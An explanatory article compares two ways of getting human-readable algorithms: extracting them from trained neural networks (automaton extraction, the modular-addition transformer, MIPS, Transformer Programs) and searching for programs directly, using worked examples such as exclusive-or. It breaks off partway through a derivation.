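# Extracting algorithms from trained neural networks versus searching directly for readable programs

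## What are the two routes to an algorithm that a person can read?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, such as the carrying method for adding two numbers on paper. People used to write nearly all the algorithms that computers run. With machine learning, a computer can find a procedure if it has enough examples of what the procedure should do, but the result usually ends up inside a neural network, as numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Researchers can get a readable version by extraction or by direct search. Extraction recovers an explicit algorithm from the internal numbers of a trained network. Direct search looks through a space of possible programs for one that does the task, without analyzing a trained network.

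### What training leaves behind

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, adds up the products, adds constants, applies a simple fixed function (such as replacing every negative value with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights. The formula's layout stays fixed, so the weights determine what it computes.

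Training starts with random weights. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples and measures the error of its outputs as a single number, the loss. It then uses calculus to find the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss would change as each weight changes, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With weights w, loss L and step size η, each round replaces w with w − η∇L(w). In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a refinement of this rule to train networks on 62 small tasks with bits and whole numbers. They trained each network for 10,000 or 20,000 rounds, with 4,096 examples per round.

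Training works because the loss varies smoothly with the weights. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) attributes the power of neural networks to this property, since the gradient gives information on how to improve at every step. A search through all Python programs has no such gradient, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length.

However, training doesn't reward a tidy layout. Many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same outputs, and training lands on one of them more or less by accident. For example, a network might keep its memory in a list of numbers h and update it to Wh + Vx + b when a new input x arrives. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W with AWA⁻¹, V with AV and b with Ab, and have the part of the network that reads the memory undo A. The outputs stay the same, but almost every weight changes. According to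 Michaud and colleagues, this freedom is why the weights of even a minimal network typically look random.

Bigger networks are even harder to read. Single neurons (the units that make up a layer) respond to several kinds of feature, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The algorithm may also be one that no person would have thought of using. The paper gives the example of a small network that learned to do modular addition, the wrap-around arithmetic of a clock face. The network did the addition with a Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts compute its outputs. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as typically starting with an already trained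 model and working backwards. Extraction is the part of that work that aims at an explicit algorithm.

### Programs from examples

Direct search belongs to an older field, program synthesis, which Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) define in *Program Synthesis* as the task of automatically finding a program that does what the user wants, as expressed in a specification. The field is usually dated to 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church posed a problem about endless input and output sequences. Given a logical condition φ(I, O) linking an input sequence I to an output sequence O, the problem is to determine whether some operator F satisfies φ(I, F(I)) for every I (Rabinovich and Fattal, 2024, *The Church Synthesis Problem over Continuous Time*). About a decade later, Büchi and Landweber showed that a procedure can decide this, according to *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints*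 (2024).

Church's φ is a specification in the strict sense, a precise statement of what a correct program must do on every allowed input. Such statements are hard to write, and Gulwani and colleagues note that a complete one was often as complicated as the program itself.

Program synthesis by example requires less of the user, who supplies some input-output pairs while the computer looks for a program that reproduces them. But many programs can fit the same pairs. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, gives the pair factorial(6) = 720 and points out that an enormous number of functions return 720 when given 6. Commercial software has the same problem. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, rewrites text based on an example or two, and Gulwani and colleagues say that the single pair "John Smith" and "Smith, J." may leave it with millions of consistent programs, most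 of which don't do what the user meant.

### A task with four rows

One small task can illustrate both routes. A program reads a stream of bits and, after each bit, must output the exclusive-or of that bit and the one before it, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. For the first bit, the missing earlier bit counts as 0.

| Previous bit | Current bit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
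| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The stream 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 therefore gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Michaud and colleagues included this task among their 62, as the parity of the last two bits.

Extraction starts with a network that has a memory, because the answer depends on an earlier bit. A recurrent network reads one bit xᵢ at a time, updates a hidden state by hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), and computes its answer from that state as yᵢ = g(hᵢ), where f and g are themselves small networks. Training on random streams adjusts its weights until the answers are correct. Michaud and colleagues' network for this task kept a single number as its hidden state and used a layer 229 units wide to turn that number into an answer. Those layer sizes imply nearly 700 weights, although the rule itself fits in a table with four rows. An analyst, or an automatic method such as their MIPS, then has to work out how the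 single number records the last two bits and write the rule in ordinary code.

Direct search needs a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of task. Here it might contain the two bits, the constants 0 and 1, and the operations *and*, *or* and *not*. The computer builds expressions in this language, shortest first, tries each on the four rows, and stops at the first one that gets them all right. How well this works depends a good deal on the language. Solar-Lezama describes a list-manipulation language so restricted that the shortest program that fits a single example of a reversed list is the correct reversal program.

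Even in a task this small, more than one rule can fit the examples. Without the last row of the table, ordinary *or* fits as well as exclusive-or. If the language allows programs with memory, more than one rule fits all four rows, because on streams of two bits the parity of *all* the bits so far gives the same final outputs as the parity of the last two. The two rules can differ once there is a third bit. After 1, 0, 0, the right answer is 0, but the running parity is 1.

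### What the result has to match

Suppose the recurrent network was trained only on ten-bit streams and goes wrong at the fortieth bit of longer ones. A perfect extraction goes wrong there too, because it reproduces the network, including its errors. Direct search doesn't start from a network, so its result has to fit the examples or a specification, if someone has written one.

Faithfulness is agreement between an extracted algorithm and the network it came from. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form. Behavioural faithfulness means that the two produce the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness means that the algorithm's steps also match the network's internal steps. For example, a program that tests whether two bits differ gives the same output for every input as a network that adds the bits and checks whether the sum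 is odd, but the program misdescribes how the network computes them. Both kinds of faithfulness are relative to a set of inputs, and both may be approximate.

The stronger kind is also hard to establish. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues. Its proof in effect shows how to pair a network with any suitable algorithm, provided that the analyst has enough freedom in translating the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. If nearly any algorithm with the right behaviour can be paired with the network, a successful pairing is weak evidence by itself that the network uses that algorithm. The evidence is stronger when the translation is compact and also works on inputs that weren't used to construct it.

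A formula can match a network closely and still do the task badly. *Faithful to What?* (2025) tests a linear formula that imitates a network's predictions of medical insurance costs. The formula scored 0.9186 for agreement with the network but underperformed on the true costs. Imitating a network this way is a simple case of distillation, in which the analyst fits a formula or program to a network's input-output behaviour without reading its internals.

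### Explaining a network or replacing it

Whether the program should reproduce the network's mistake at the fortieth bit depends on what the program is for. If it is meant as an explanation, people keep running the network and consult the program to understand it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as knowledge of the mechanisms that lets someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. A program that silently corrects the mistake is bad for this purpose, because its reader would expect a right answer at the fortieth bit when the network would give a wrong one.

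*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an account of a network's average behaviour can miss an internal pathway that becomes active only on unusual or adversarial prompts. Those are often the prompts that matter most in safety work.

In replacement use, people discard the network and run the program. Tegmark and Omohundro argue for this because they see learning as the advantage of neural networks. Once training has found a good algorithm, they expect conventional software to run it just as efficiently, in a form that people can verify. This depends on someone first extracting the algorithm. If they can, the program's correctness matters more than reproducing the network's errors. MIPS, for example, rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number, which can make the program slightly less faithful to the network but more correct on a task about exact bits.

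A program found by direct search is suited to replacing a network, or to doing a task for which no network was ever trained. It can explain a network only if the search uses that network's outputs as its examples. Even then, it is behaviourally faithful at best, meaning that it matches the network's outputs but not necessarily its internal computation.

### Three measures for comparing the routes

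Human understanding is the hardest of the three to define. One measure is simulatability, or how well a person can work out a model's output by following its steps. Anyone can do this in their head for the exclusive-or table. For the 229-unit network, it would take several hundred multiplications and additions per bit, and the person would get the answer without understanding the rule. Program length is easier to measure and roughly indicates how understandable a program is, but a short program can still use an operation the reader doesn't know. Legibility can also conflict with faithfulness. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a faithful circuit (a working part of the network, picked out as an explanation) can be too large to understand.

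Formal guarantees vary in strength. On streams of exactly twenty bits, the exclusive-or task has 1,048,576 possible inputs. Testing 65,536 of them, the size of the test batches that Michaud and colleagues used, covers at most a sixteenth, so a program that passes is well tested but not proved correct. A computer could check all the inputs and so produce a certificate, a checkable proof that the program meets its specification on a stated set of inputs. That certificate would not cover streams of twenty-one bits, but a general proof, by induction on the length of the stream, would cover every length. Any guarantee stronger than testing needs a specification to prove the program against, which a handful of examples does not supply. For an extracted program, someone may also want a separate proof that it agrees with the network.

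Both routes require computation and human labour. Extraction requires training a network before there is any code to read, and then analysing it. It often requires training more than one. Michaud and colleagues trained five, from different random starts, at each size they tried. Direct search uses its computation on candidate programs instead. Earlier interpretability work mostly relied on people inspecting one network at a time, and according to Michaud and colleagues it produced pseudocode at best. For direct search, somebody has to design the language the programs are written in. Solar-Lezama says that this notation will often have to be specific to the problem, and expressive enough to contain a solution but not much more, so the designer may do part of the solving before the search begins.

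## How is an algorithm extracted from a trained network?

Researchers have extracted algorithms from trained networks since the 1990s, starting with finite state machines from recurrent networks. A finite state machine has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. In this work, each state is also labeled accept or reject, so the machine sorts sequences of symbols into two classes.

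A recurrent network can sort streams too, but its hidden state is a list of real numbers, which can take far more values than any readable table has rows. Extracting a machine therefore requires deciding which hidden states to treat as the same. In 1996 Omlin and Giles did this by dividing the range of each hidden number into equal intervals and treating each box this created as one state. Their networks had eight hidden numbers. A network with fifty would have 2⁵⁰ boxes, about 10¹⁵, even if each range were divided only in two.

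### Querying a recurrent network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids fixing the boxes in advance. It uses L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite state machine from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. Here the teacher is the trained network. A membership query checks whether the teacher accepts a particular stream. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is right. If it is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a stream that the machine misclassifies.

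The exclusive-or task from the previous section shows how L* works. Suppose a network does that task perfectly, and say that it accepts a stream if its output after the last bit is 1. Membership queries on short streams show that it rejects the empty stream and 0, accepts 1 and 10, and rejects 11. A machine with two states fits these answers. One state rejects and the other accepts, a 1 switches between them, and a 0 changes nothing. But it computes the running parity of *all* the bits, which is the wrong rule.

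The counterexample 100 exposes the mistake, since the machine accepts it and the network rejects it. L* then looks for streams that it wrongly assigned to the same state. The network accepts both 1 and 10, but if another 0 follows, it accepts the longer version of 1 and rejects the longer version of 10, so they need separate states. The same test separates the empty stream from 11. The result is a machine with four states, and it is correct:

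| State | Last bit | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0 | 0 | A | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | C | D |
| C | 0 | 1 | A | B |
| D | 1 | 0 | C | D |

A computer can answer a membership query by running the network on the stream and reading its output. Equivalence queries are hard because nobody can run the network on every possible stream. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, cruder machine, which they build by sorting the network's hidden states into boxes, starting with a single box for all of them. The program explores the crude machine and the L* machine side by side until they conflict, then runs the network on the stream that exposed the conflict. If the L* machine is wrong, that stream becomes its next counterexample. If the crude machine is wrong, the program splits one of its boxes in two and restarts the comparison.

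Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network, so each state in the final machine is needed to handle some actual input. However, the two machines can agree with each other while both differ from the network, so the method gives good evidence, but not proof, that the final machine behaves like the network.

Extraction works well on networks that have learned a simple rule. Weiss and colleagues recovered the right machine for all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple rules for bit streams (one accepts any stream without three 0s in a row), in under two seconds each. They also trained networks with up to 500 hidden units per layer on random ten-state machines. The extracted machines agreed with their networks on over 99% of sampled streams, even when the streams were 1,000 symbols long.

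A failed extraction can still help explain a network by revealing errors that the test set missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all of its 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extraction then ran out of time, and its last complete proposal had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training examples. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine describes what this network learned.

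A state table is also a poor way to represent counting. To check whether parentheses balance, a person would count the open ones, and a formula for updating that count would cover every depth of nesting. A finite state machine can't count without limit, so it needs new states for each extra level. On this task, each counterexample added one level to the extracted machine, which had reached a depth of eight when time ran out.

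### Modular addition in a transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, extracted a formula by hand from a small transformer. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in their input. This one was trained to add whole numbers modulo 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and subtracting 113 leaves 13. The network was not given this rule, only the correct answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

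To turn numbers into waves, the network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrap-around comes for free because a full turn leads back to the start. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with the school identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

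sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then scores every candidate answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. But with one frequency, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, which is only slightly lower. The network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores, so the waves reinforce one another at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else. If all five count equally, the right answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 5, while the best wrong answers, 29 and 110, score about 2.6.

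Nanda and colleagues supported this reading by showing that the table of numbers representing the inputs had significant strength at only six frequencies, five of which the later layers used. They also found that the matrix leading from the last hidden layer to the scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines of those five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of its size. Of the 512 neurons in that layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

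These patterns could exist without the network depending on them, so the researchers also altered the computation. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores seriously harmed performance, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%. Blocking the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. These tests bear on explanatory faithfulness because they interfere with the internal steps as well as comparing outputs. The match isn't perfect, since the remaining 79 neurons fit the pattern less well and the five-frequency formula accounts for about 95% of the variation in the scores.

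The stage of training at which researchers examine the network also matters. The network showed "grokking", meaning it fitted its training examples early but began to give right answers to new ones only much later. Nanda and colleagues found that it mostly memorised for the first 1,400 passes through the data and built up the wave algorithm between about 1,400 and 9,400. It then shed the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped. Someone who examined the network at pass 5,000 would find both a lookup table and a partly built algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that researchers usually devise measures of such hidden progress by analysing the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages, so they still have to work out the algorithm first.

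An algorithm found in one network may not be the one that another network uses for the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found that transformers learn one of two algorithms for modular addition. They called one "Clock", because it resembles how people read a clock, and the other "Pizza", which is less familiar but still interpretable. Each new network therefore needs its own analysis, and Nanda and colleagues say that theirs took significant manual effort.

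### How MIPS automates the work

MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) combines the two ideas above. It treats a recurrent network as a finite state machine, then looks for formulas that describe the machine's table. It goes from training to finished Python code without human inspection.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. Five whole numbers define the network's layout: the size of the hidden state, and the width and depth of two small networks, f, which updates the hidden state, and g, which computes the answer. Michaud and colleagues allow about 75 million combinations and rank them, giving priority first to shallow networks, then to a small hidden state, then to narrow layers. Training every candidate would be impractical, so MIPS increases the rank by about 19% after each failure. Once a network succeeds, MIPS uses binary search on the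 ranks below it to look for a smaller one.

This ranking explains why the search chose an exclusive-or network with a layer 229 units wide but a hidden state of only one number. Michaud and colleagues print the program that MIPS extracted from this network. The program stores two bits, the latest input and the exclusive-or of that input and the one before. Two bits have four combinations, so the network must have recorded four states, the same four that L* finds, as four clusters of values of the hidden state.

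The next stage tidies up the weights. Training leaves the hidden state in arbitrary coordinates, as the previous section explained, and MIPS replaces them with convenient ones. It applies five "normalizers", always in the same order:

- Whitening rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in all directions. It is there only to limit numerical errors in the step that follows.
- The Jordan step picks coordinates in which the matrix W, which carries the hidden state forward, is as close to diagonal as possible. In a diagonal W, no hidden number affects any other. Some matrices can't be made diagonal, such as that of a memory that passes each input down to a second slot, and for these the Jordan form allows extra ones just above the diagonal.
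- The Toeplitz step uses the freedom that remains, meaning changes of coordinates that leave W as it is, to simplify the matrix V through which new inputs enter.
- De-biasing removes constants that have no lasting effect on the hidden state and corrects for them in the output.
- Quantization rounds weights that are nearly whole numbers, as described earlier.

The Jordan step is delicate because trained weights are never exact. Training may leave a small number δ where W should contain a zero. The matrix can then be made diagonal, but the coordinates that do this change drastically as δ shrinks. Michaud and colleagues therefore treat values below a set tolerance as zero.

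One example shows how much the normalizers help. The programs extracted from the network before and after simplification both compute the sum of the last five numbers. The first updates its five variables with formulas like b − c − d − e + x + 480, and nobody would guess the task from reading it. In the second, each new number enters the first variable, the older ones move down one place, and the output is a + b + c + d + e.

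### From clusters to formulas

MIPS then turns the continuous hidden states into exact values, a step called discretisation. If the inputs come from a finite set, the hidden states after a given number of steps do too, and in practice many of them cluster together. MIPS reads the clusters as whole numbers if they form a regular grid, or as bits if the number of clusters is a power of two.

For the grid, Michaud and colleagues give an example with a single hidden number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the gaps between the other pairs are 4.5, 4.5 and 6.0. The largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor finds it by repeated division: 4.5 is once 3.0 with 1.5 left over, and 3.0 is exactly twice 1.5. With a spacing of 1.5 and an offset of 0.2, the hidden values become

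1.7 = 1.5 × 1 + 0.2, 3.2 = 1.5 × 2 + 0.2, 6.2 = 1.5 × 4 + 0.2, 7.7 = 1.5 × 5 + 0.2.

So the network was storing 1, 2, 4 and 5. The value for 3 would be 4.7, which never appeared in the data, but a formula in whole numbers also covers 3. The offset is partly a matter of choice. An offset of 1.7 would give 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the program would then have to add 1 somewhere else.

Real hidden states are noisy, so the division always leaves a remainder. MIPS stops when the remainder falls below a threshold, tries a range of thresholds, and keeps the grid that gives the shortest description of the data. When there are several hidden numbers, it applies the same method to the areas or volumes of the grid's cells. If f is linear, MIPS can calculate the grid's spacing directly from the weights.

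In an example with bits, a network adds two binary numbers. It reads them from the lowest digit up, one digit of each at a time, and outputs the digits of the sum. About 10,000 recorded hidden states form four tight clusters. For each cluster and each of the four possible pairs of input bits, MIPS records which cluster comes next, which gives a table with sixteen rows. It then gives each cluster a two-bit label, trying all 24 possible assignments and keeping the one that leads to the shortest program.

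In the winning assignment, one bit is the latest output digit and the other is the carry. If b is the carry and c and d are the new input bits, the new output is the exclusive-or of b, c and d, and the new carry is 1 if b + c + d is greater than 1. Michaud and colleagues recognised this as the ripple-carry adder, the binary version of carrying on paper. Here it is adding 6 (0110) and 3 (0011):

| Digit, from the lowest | Carry in | Input bits | Output | Carry out |
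|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the output is 1001, which is 9.

MIPS finds the formulas by symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits numerical data. For bits, it can always list the input combinations that give 1 and join them with *or*. If the order of the bits doesn't matter, it also tries a formula in their sum, which produced b + c + d > 1, and keeps the shorter of the two. For whole numbers, it fits a linear formula if one exists and rounds the coefficients. If none exists, it tries every formula of up to six symbols built from the variables, constants and ten operations, and checks each one against 100 data points.

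That last resort is direct search inside an extraction method. Michaud and colleagues call their approach search-free because the learning happens while the network trains. MIPS does avoid searching for the whole program at once, because training splits the problem up and the search only has to find one update rule at a time.

An extracted formula can be correct but needlessly complicated. Outputting the *and* of two bits requires no memory, but MIPS produced a program for this task with two memory bits, one of them updated by a rule with six clauses joined by *or*. Checking the cases confirms that the output is always right. The clauses refer to old memory bits that don't affect the answer, because the extracted state carries information the task doesn't require.

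### What the benchmark measured

Michaud and colleagues compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest language model in January 2024. MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so both solved 19, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the remaining 19.

Michaud and colleagues discarded every task that their networks failed to learn with 100% accuracy, because they wanted to test extraction and not training. The score of 32 therefore measures how often MIPS can extract an algorithm from a network that has already learned the task. The odds are lower for someone who starts with a new task and no network, because training can fail first. Some of the tasks are also similar to each other. Eleven of the 32 successes compute either the sum of the last few numbers or the number from a few steps back, and all eleven can be done with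 the same line of delayed values.

GPT-4 Turbo and MIPS also had different information. GPT-4 Turbo was given one input list and one output list, each ten items long, and had three attempts at each task. MIPS's networks were trained on thousands of examples in every round. But GPT-4 Turbo had learned from a great deal of human code, and MIPS from none. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can show that MIPS solves some tasks a language model fails, but never that MIPS is better. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old, so the 13 tasks it missed are weak evidence of what current models would miss.

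MIPS's own failures are more lasting evidence. They depend heavily on the kind of formula that a task requires:

| Method for finding the formulas | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean regression | 15 | 10 |
| Brute-force formula search | 27 | 5 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

MIPS solves nearly all linear tasks but fewer than one in five of those that need a brute-force search. It fails on some tasks that closely resemble ones it solves. For example, it can add in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and it can keep a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

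Michaud and colleagues trace many failures to the step before the formula search. Noise and non-linearity blur the grid, so a few entries in the table come out wrong. A person can still see the rule in such a table, but a single wrong entry makes a search for an exact formula fail. In other cases the network doesn't behave like a finite state machine. On the task of finding the number that has come up most often, the networks stored continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent.

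The formula language also limits the results. It has no operation for the larger or smaller of two numbers, which may be why MIPS failed to solve the running maximum and minimum tasks, while GPT-4 Turbo solved both. Some tasks that are trivial in code are awkward for these networks. Checking whether a number is even takes one short expression in Python, but the smallest network that MIPS found for it had five hidden numbers and a layer 163 units wide. GPT-4 Turbo also solved this task.

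### The cost of labelling clusters

Even with perfect clusters, MIPS would become impractical as the number of bits grows, because it tries every way of assigning the labels to the clusters. With b bits there are 2^b clusters, and therefore (2^b)! possible assignments.

| Bits | Clusters | Possible labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 16 | about 2 × 10¹³ |
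| 5 | 32 | about 3 × 10³⁵ |

At a million labellings per second, checking every labelling takes 0.04 seconds for three bits and 242 days for four. Some labellings are duplicates, because swapping the names of the bits doesn't change the program. Skipping them cuts the four-bit time by a factor of 24, to ten days, but the saving hardly matters at five bits.

The parity tasks fit this pattern. MIPS solved the parity of the last two bits, which needs four states, and of the last three, which needs eight, but failed on the last four, which needs sixteen. Michaud and colleagues don't give a cause for that failure. The computation needed for labelling can't explain all the other failures, because MIPS also failed on tasks about alternating bits that need at most eight states.

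The geometry of the clusters could sometimes make the search unnecessary. If four clusters form a parallelogram, one pair of parallel sides can stand for the first bit and the other pair for the second. Michaud and colleagues saw such shapes in some networks, but in others the clusters looked more random. They suggest that a network gains little from a neat arrangement when its next operation is non-linear.

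### Larger networks

This kind of extraction is still far from working on large language models. They are transformers, not recurrent networks, and Michaud and colleagues list transformers, continuous quantities and bigger networks as future work. However, some of the structures found in small networks also appear in large ones. In *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Liao (2024) studied how language models calculate dates, where days of the week wrap around after seven and months after twelve. He reports that the models represent days and months as points on a circle, much as the small transformer does with its numbers. In Mistral, he also moved the internal state around that circle and recorded which day the model then favoured. This shows how the models represent one kind of quantity, but it doesn't provide a program for calculating dates or for anything else the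 models do.

Newer methods for larger networks also mostly produce partial descriptions. Parameter decomposition, developed in 2025, splits a network's weights into a sum of simpler components, aiming for each input to need only a few of them. Together the components still run as the original network, but each one is a collection of numbers, and somebody has to work out what it computes.

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic applied to its Claude models in 2025, produces a separate graph for each prompt. It replaces some of the model's layers with a substitute whose units are easier to interpret, then graphs how those units influenced one another in producing the answer. Each graph must include error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. Researchers can use the graph to explain an answer, but they can't run it in place of the model.

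Decompiling a transformer means translating its weights into runnable code. This is easier if training has already pushed the network towards exact steps, as it does in the Discrete Transformer. Another approach is to have a language model write the code. To replace the network, the code must cover every input the network was meant to handle, so a list of weight components or a graph for a single prompt is not enough.

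## Can a network be trained so that its algorithm can be read off?

Researchers have trained small transformers that they can translate into code almost mechanically. Before training, they restrict what the network's parts can do. These restrictions rule out the tangled arrangements that make ordinary transformers hard to read, but they also limit what the network can compute and make it harder to train.

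### Features that share directions

A transformer represents each item of its input, called a token, as a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these numbers and adds the result back to them. Researchers call this running total, which all the layers share, the residual stream.

Networks often track more features than the list has numbers, so they store each feature as a direction, and the directions overlap. Suppose two numbers store three features, A, B and C, as arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. To check for A, an analyst measures how far the stored point lies along A's arrow. The reading is 1 if only A is present, but −0.5 if only B is present, even though B is unrelated to A. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the reading is 0, the same as if none were.

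This overlap is called superposition. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the main obstacle to extracting formulas from transformers, because symbolic regression needs cleanly separated inputs and outputs.

### A language for what transformers compute

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations roughly correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Tracr* (2023) illustrates them with the word "hello", whose tokens are its five letters and whose indices are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. An elementwise operation, which roughly corresponds to the small networks (MLPs) inside a transformer's layers, treats each position separately, so tripling the indices gives 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. A select-aggregate operation, which roughly corresponds to an attention head, moves information between positions. It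 builds a table of which positions each position should take values from, then combines those values.

The exclusive-or task takes one select-aggregate operation, which fetches the previous bit, and one elementwise operation, which compares it with the current bit. The task therefore needs only a one-layer transformer with one attention head. Any RASP program implies such requirements, and *Thinking Like Transformers* reports that they helped predict how many layers and heads trained transformers needed.

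*Tracr* compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman, Wettig and Chen went in the opposite direction in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). They trained a restricted transformer, which they called a Transformer Program, and converted it into Python.

A Transformer Program gives every variable its own block of the residual stream, so variables can't overlap. With m variables that each have k possible values, every position starts with mk zeros and ones, according to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024). Each part of the network reads only the variables selected for it. An attention head either copies a value from one matching position or adds up values from all of them, and an MLP works as a lookup table.

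### From mixtures to exact choices

Gradient descent changes weights a little at a time, but a head that must read one variable or another can't switch a little at a time. Training therefore starts with mixtures. Each option i has an adjustable score sᵢ, and the head reads a blend in which that option's share is

exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ).

Here τ is the temperature. If two options score 2 and 1, a temperature of 10 gives them shares of 52% and 48%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring option 99.995%. Training gradually lowers the temperature, usually with random noise added to the scores so that the network tries different options early on.

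A network that works well with mixtures may fail once its choices become exact. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested Transformer Programs on nine small tasks. Partway through training, one network for adding one- or two-digit numbers got 90.50% of sums right using mixtures, but the Python code extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% right. By the end of training, the network's accuracy was 56.12%. On a counting task, five networks all scored above 99.89% with mixtures, but only one ended with a perfect program.

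Scores that count individual symbols hide many of these errors. The best of 240 addition networks got 75.12% of its output symbols right but only 2.73% of complete answers. Lee and colleagues raised the share of complete answers that were right to 76.30% by changing the mix of training examples, the network's size and the length of training.

Readable code can help people find out why a network fails. One program, which labels each number in a list with how often it occurs, got every test example right, but an automated check found that it answered 6 when given seven copies of the number 4. The code showed that it had counted the seven copies correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had required a 7. Lee and colleagues fixed the error by adding examples with larger counts and retraining.

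Longer programs are much harder to follow. Those for ranking numbers by frequency have over 2,000 lines and 96 learned attention and MLP components, and they choose each answer by adding up decimal weights. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, a program should answer 4, 3, 1, but one answered 4, 4, 1. It had counted the 4s correctly, but the weights attached to that count lowered the score for 3, the right second answer, by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes this way, but they couldn't recover the whole ranking algorithm.

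### Pointers and small arithmetic units

The Discrete Transformer, which Zhang and colleagues built on the same ideas, is designed to yield short formulas. Each variable in its residual stream is a single number. An ordinary transformer adds a layer's output to the existing numbers, but this one appends it as a new entry, so earlier results stay intact. Each attention head picks one position in the sequence and copies one number from it. Small, shallow networks do the arithmetic, and each normally reads only two numbers. The final output is a weighted sum of the variables.

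During training, the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1. The rule that sets each option's share of the mixture also changes gradually, until it can give losing options a share of exactly zero.

Zhang and colleagues then extract the algorithm one part at a time. They use each attention head's recorded behaviour to test whether it always looks back a fixed number of places or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. Some heads do neither, but their outputs on these tasks are negligible or unused. For each arithmetic unit, they record inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression to find a formula, which is a small-scale form of distillation. Finally, they work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its definition until only the original inputs remain.

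### The exclusive-or program by hand

The code extracted for the exclusive-or task has two attention heads that both fetch the previous bit, followed by one arithmetic unit. If x is the current bit and y the previous one, the unit computes

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61,

and the program outputs

−0.56v + 0.17x + 0.10y + 0.07y.

The previous bit appears twice because both heads fetched it. Multiplying out the unit's formula gives

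v ≈ 3.57xy − 1.464x − 1.464y − 0.010.

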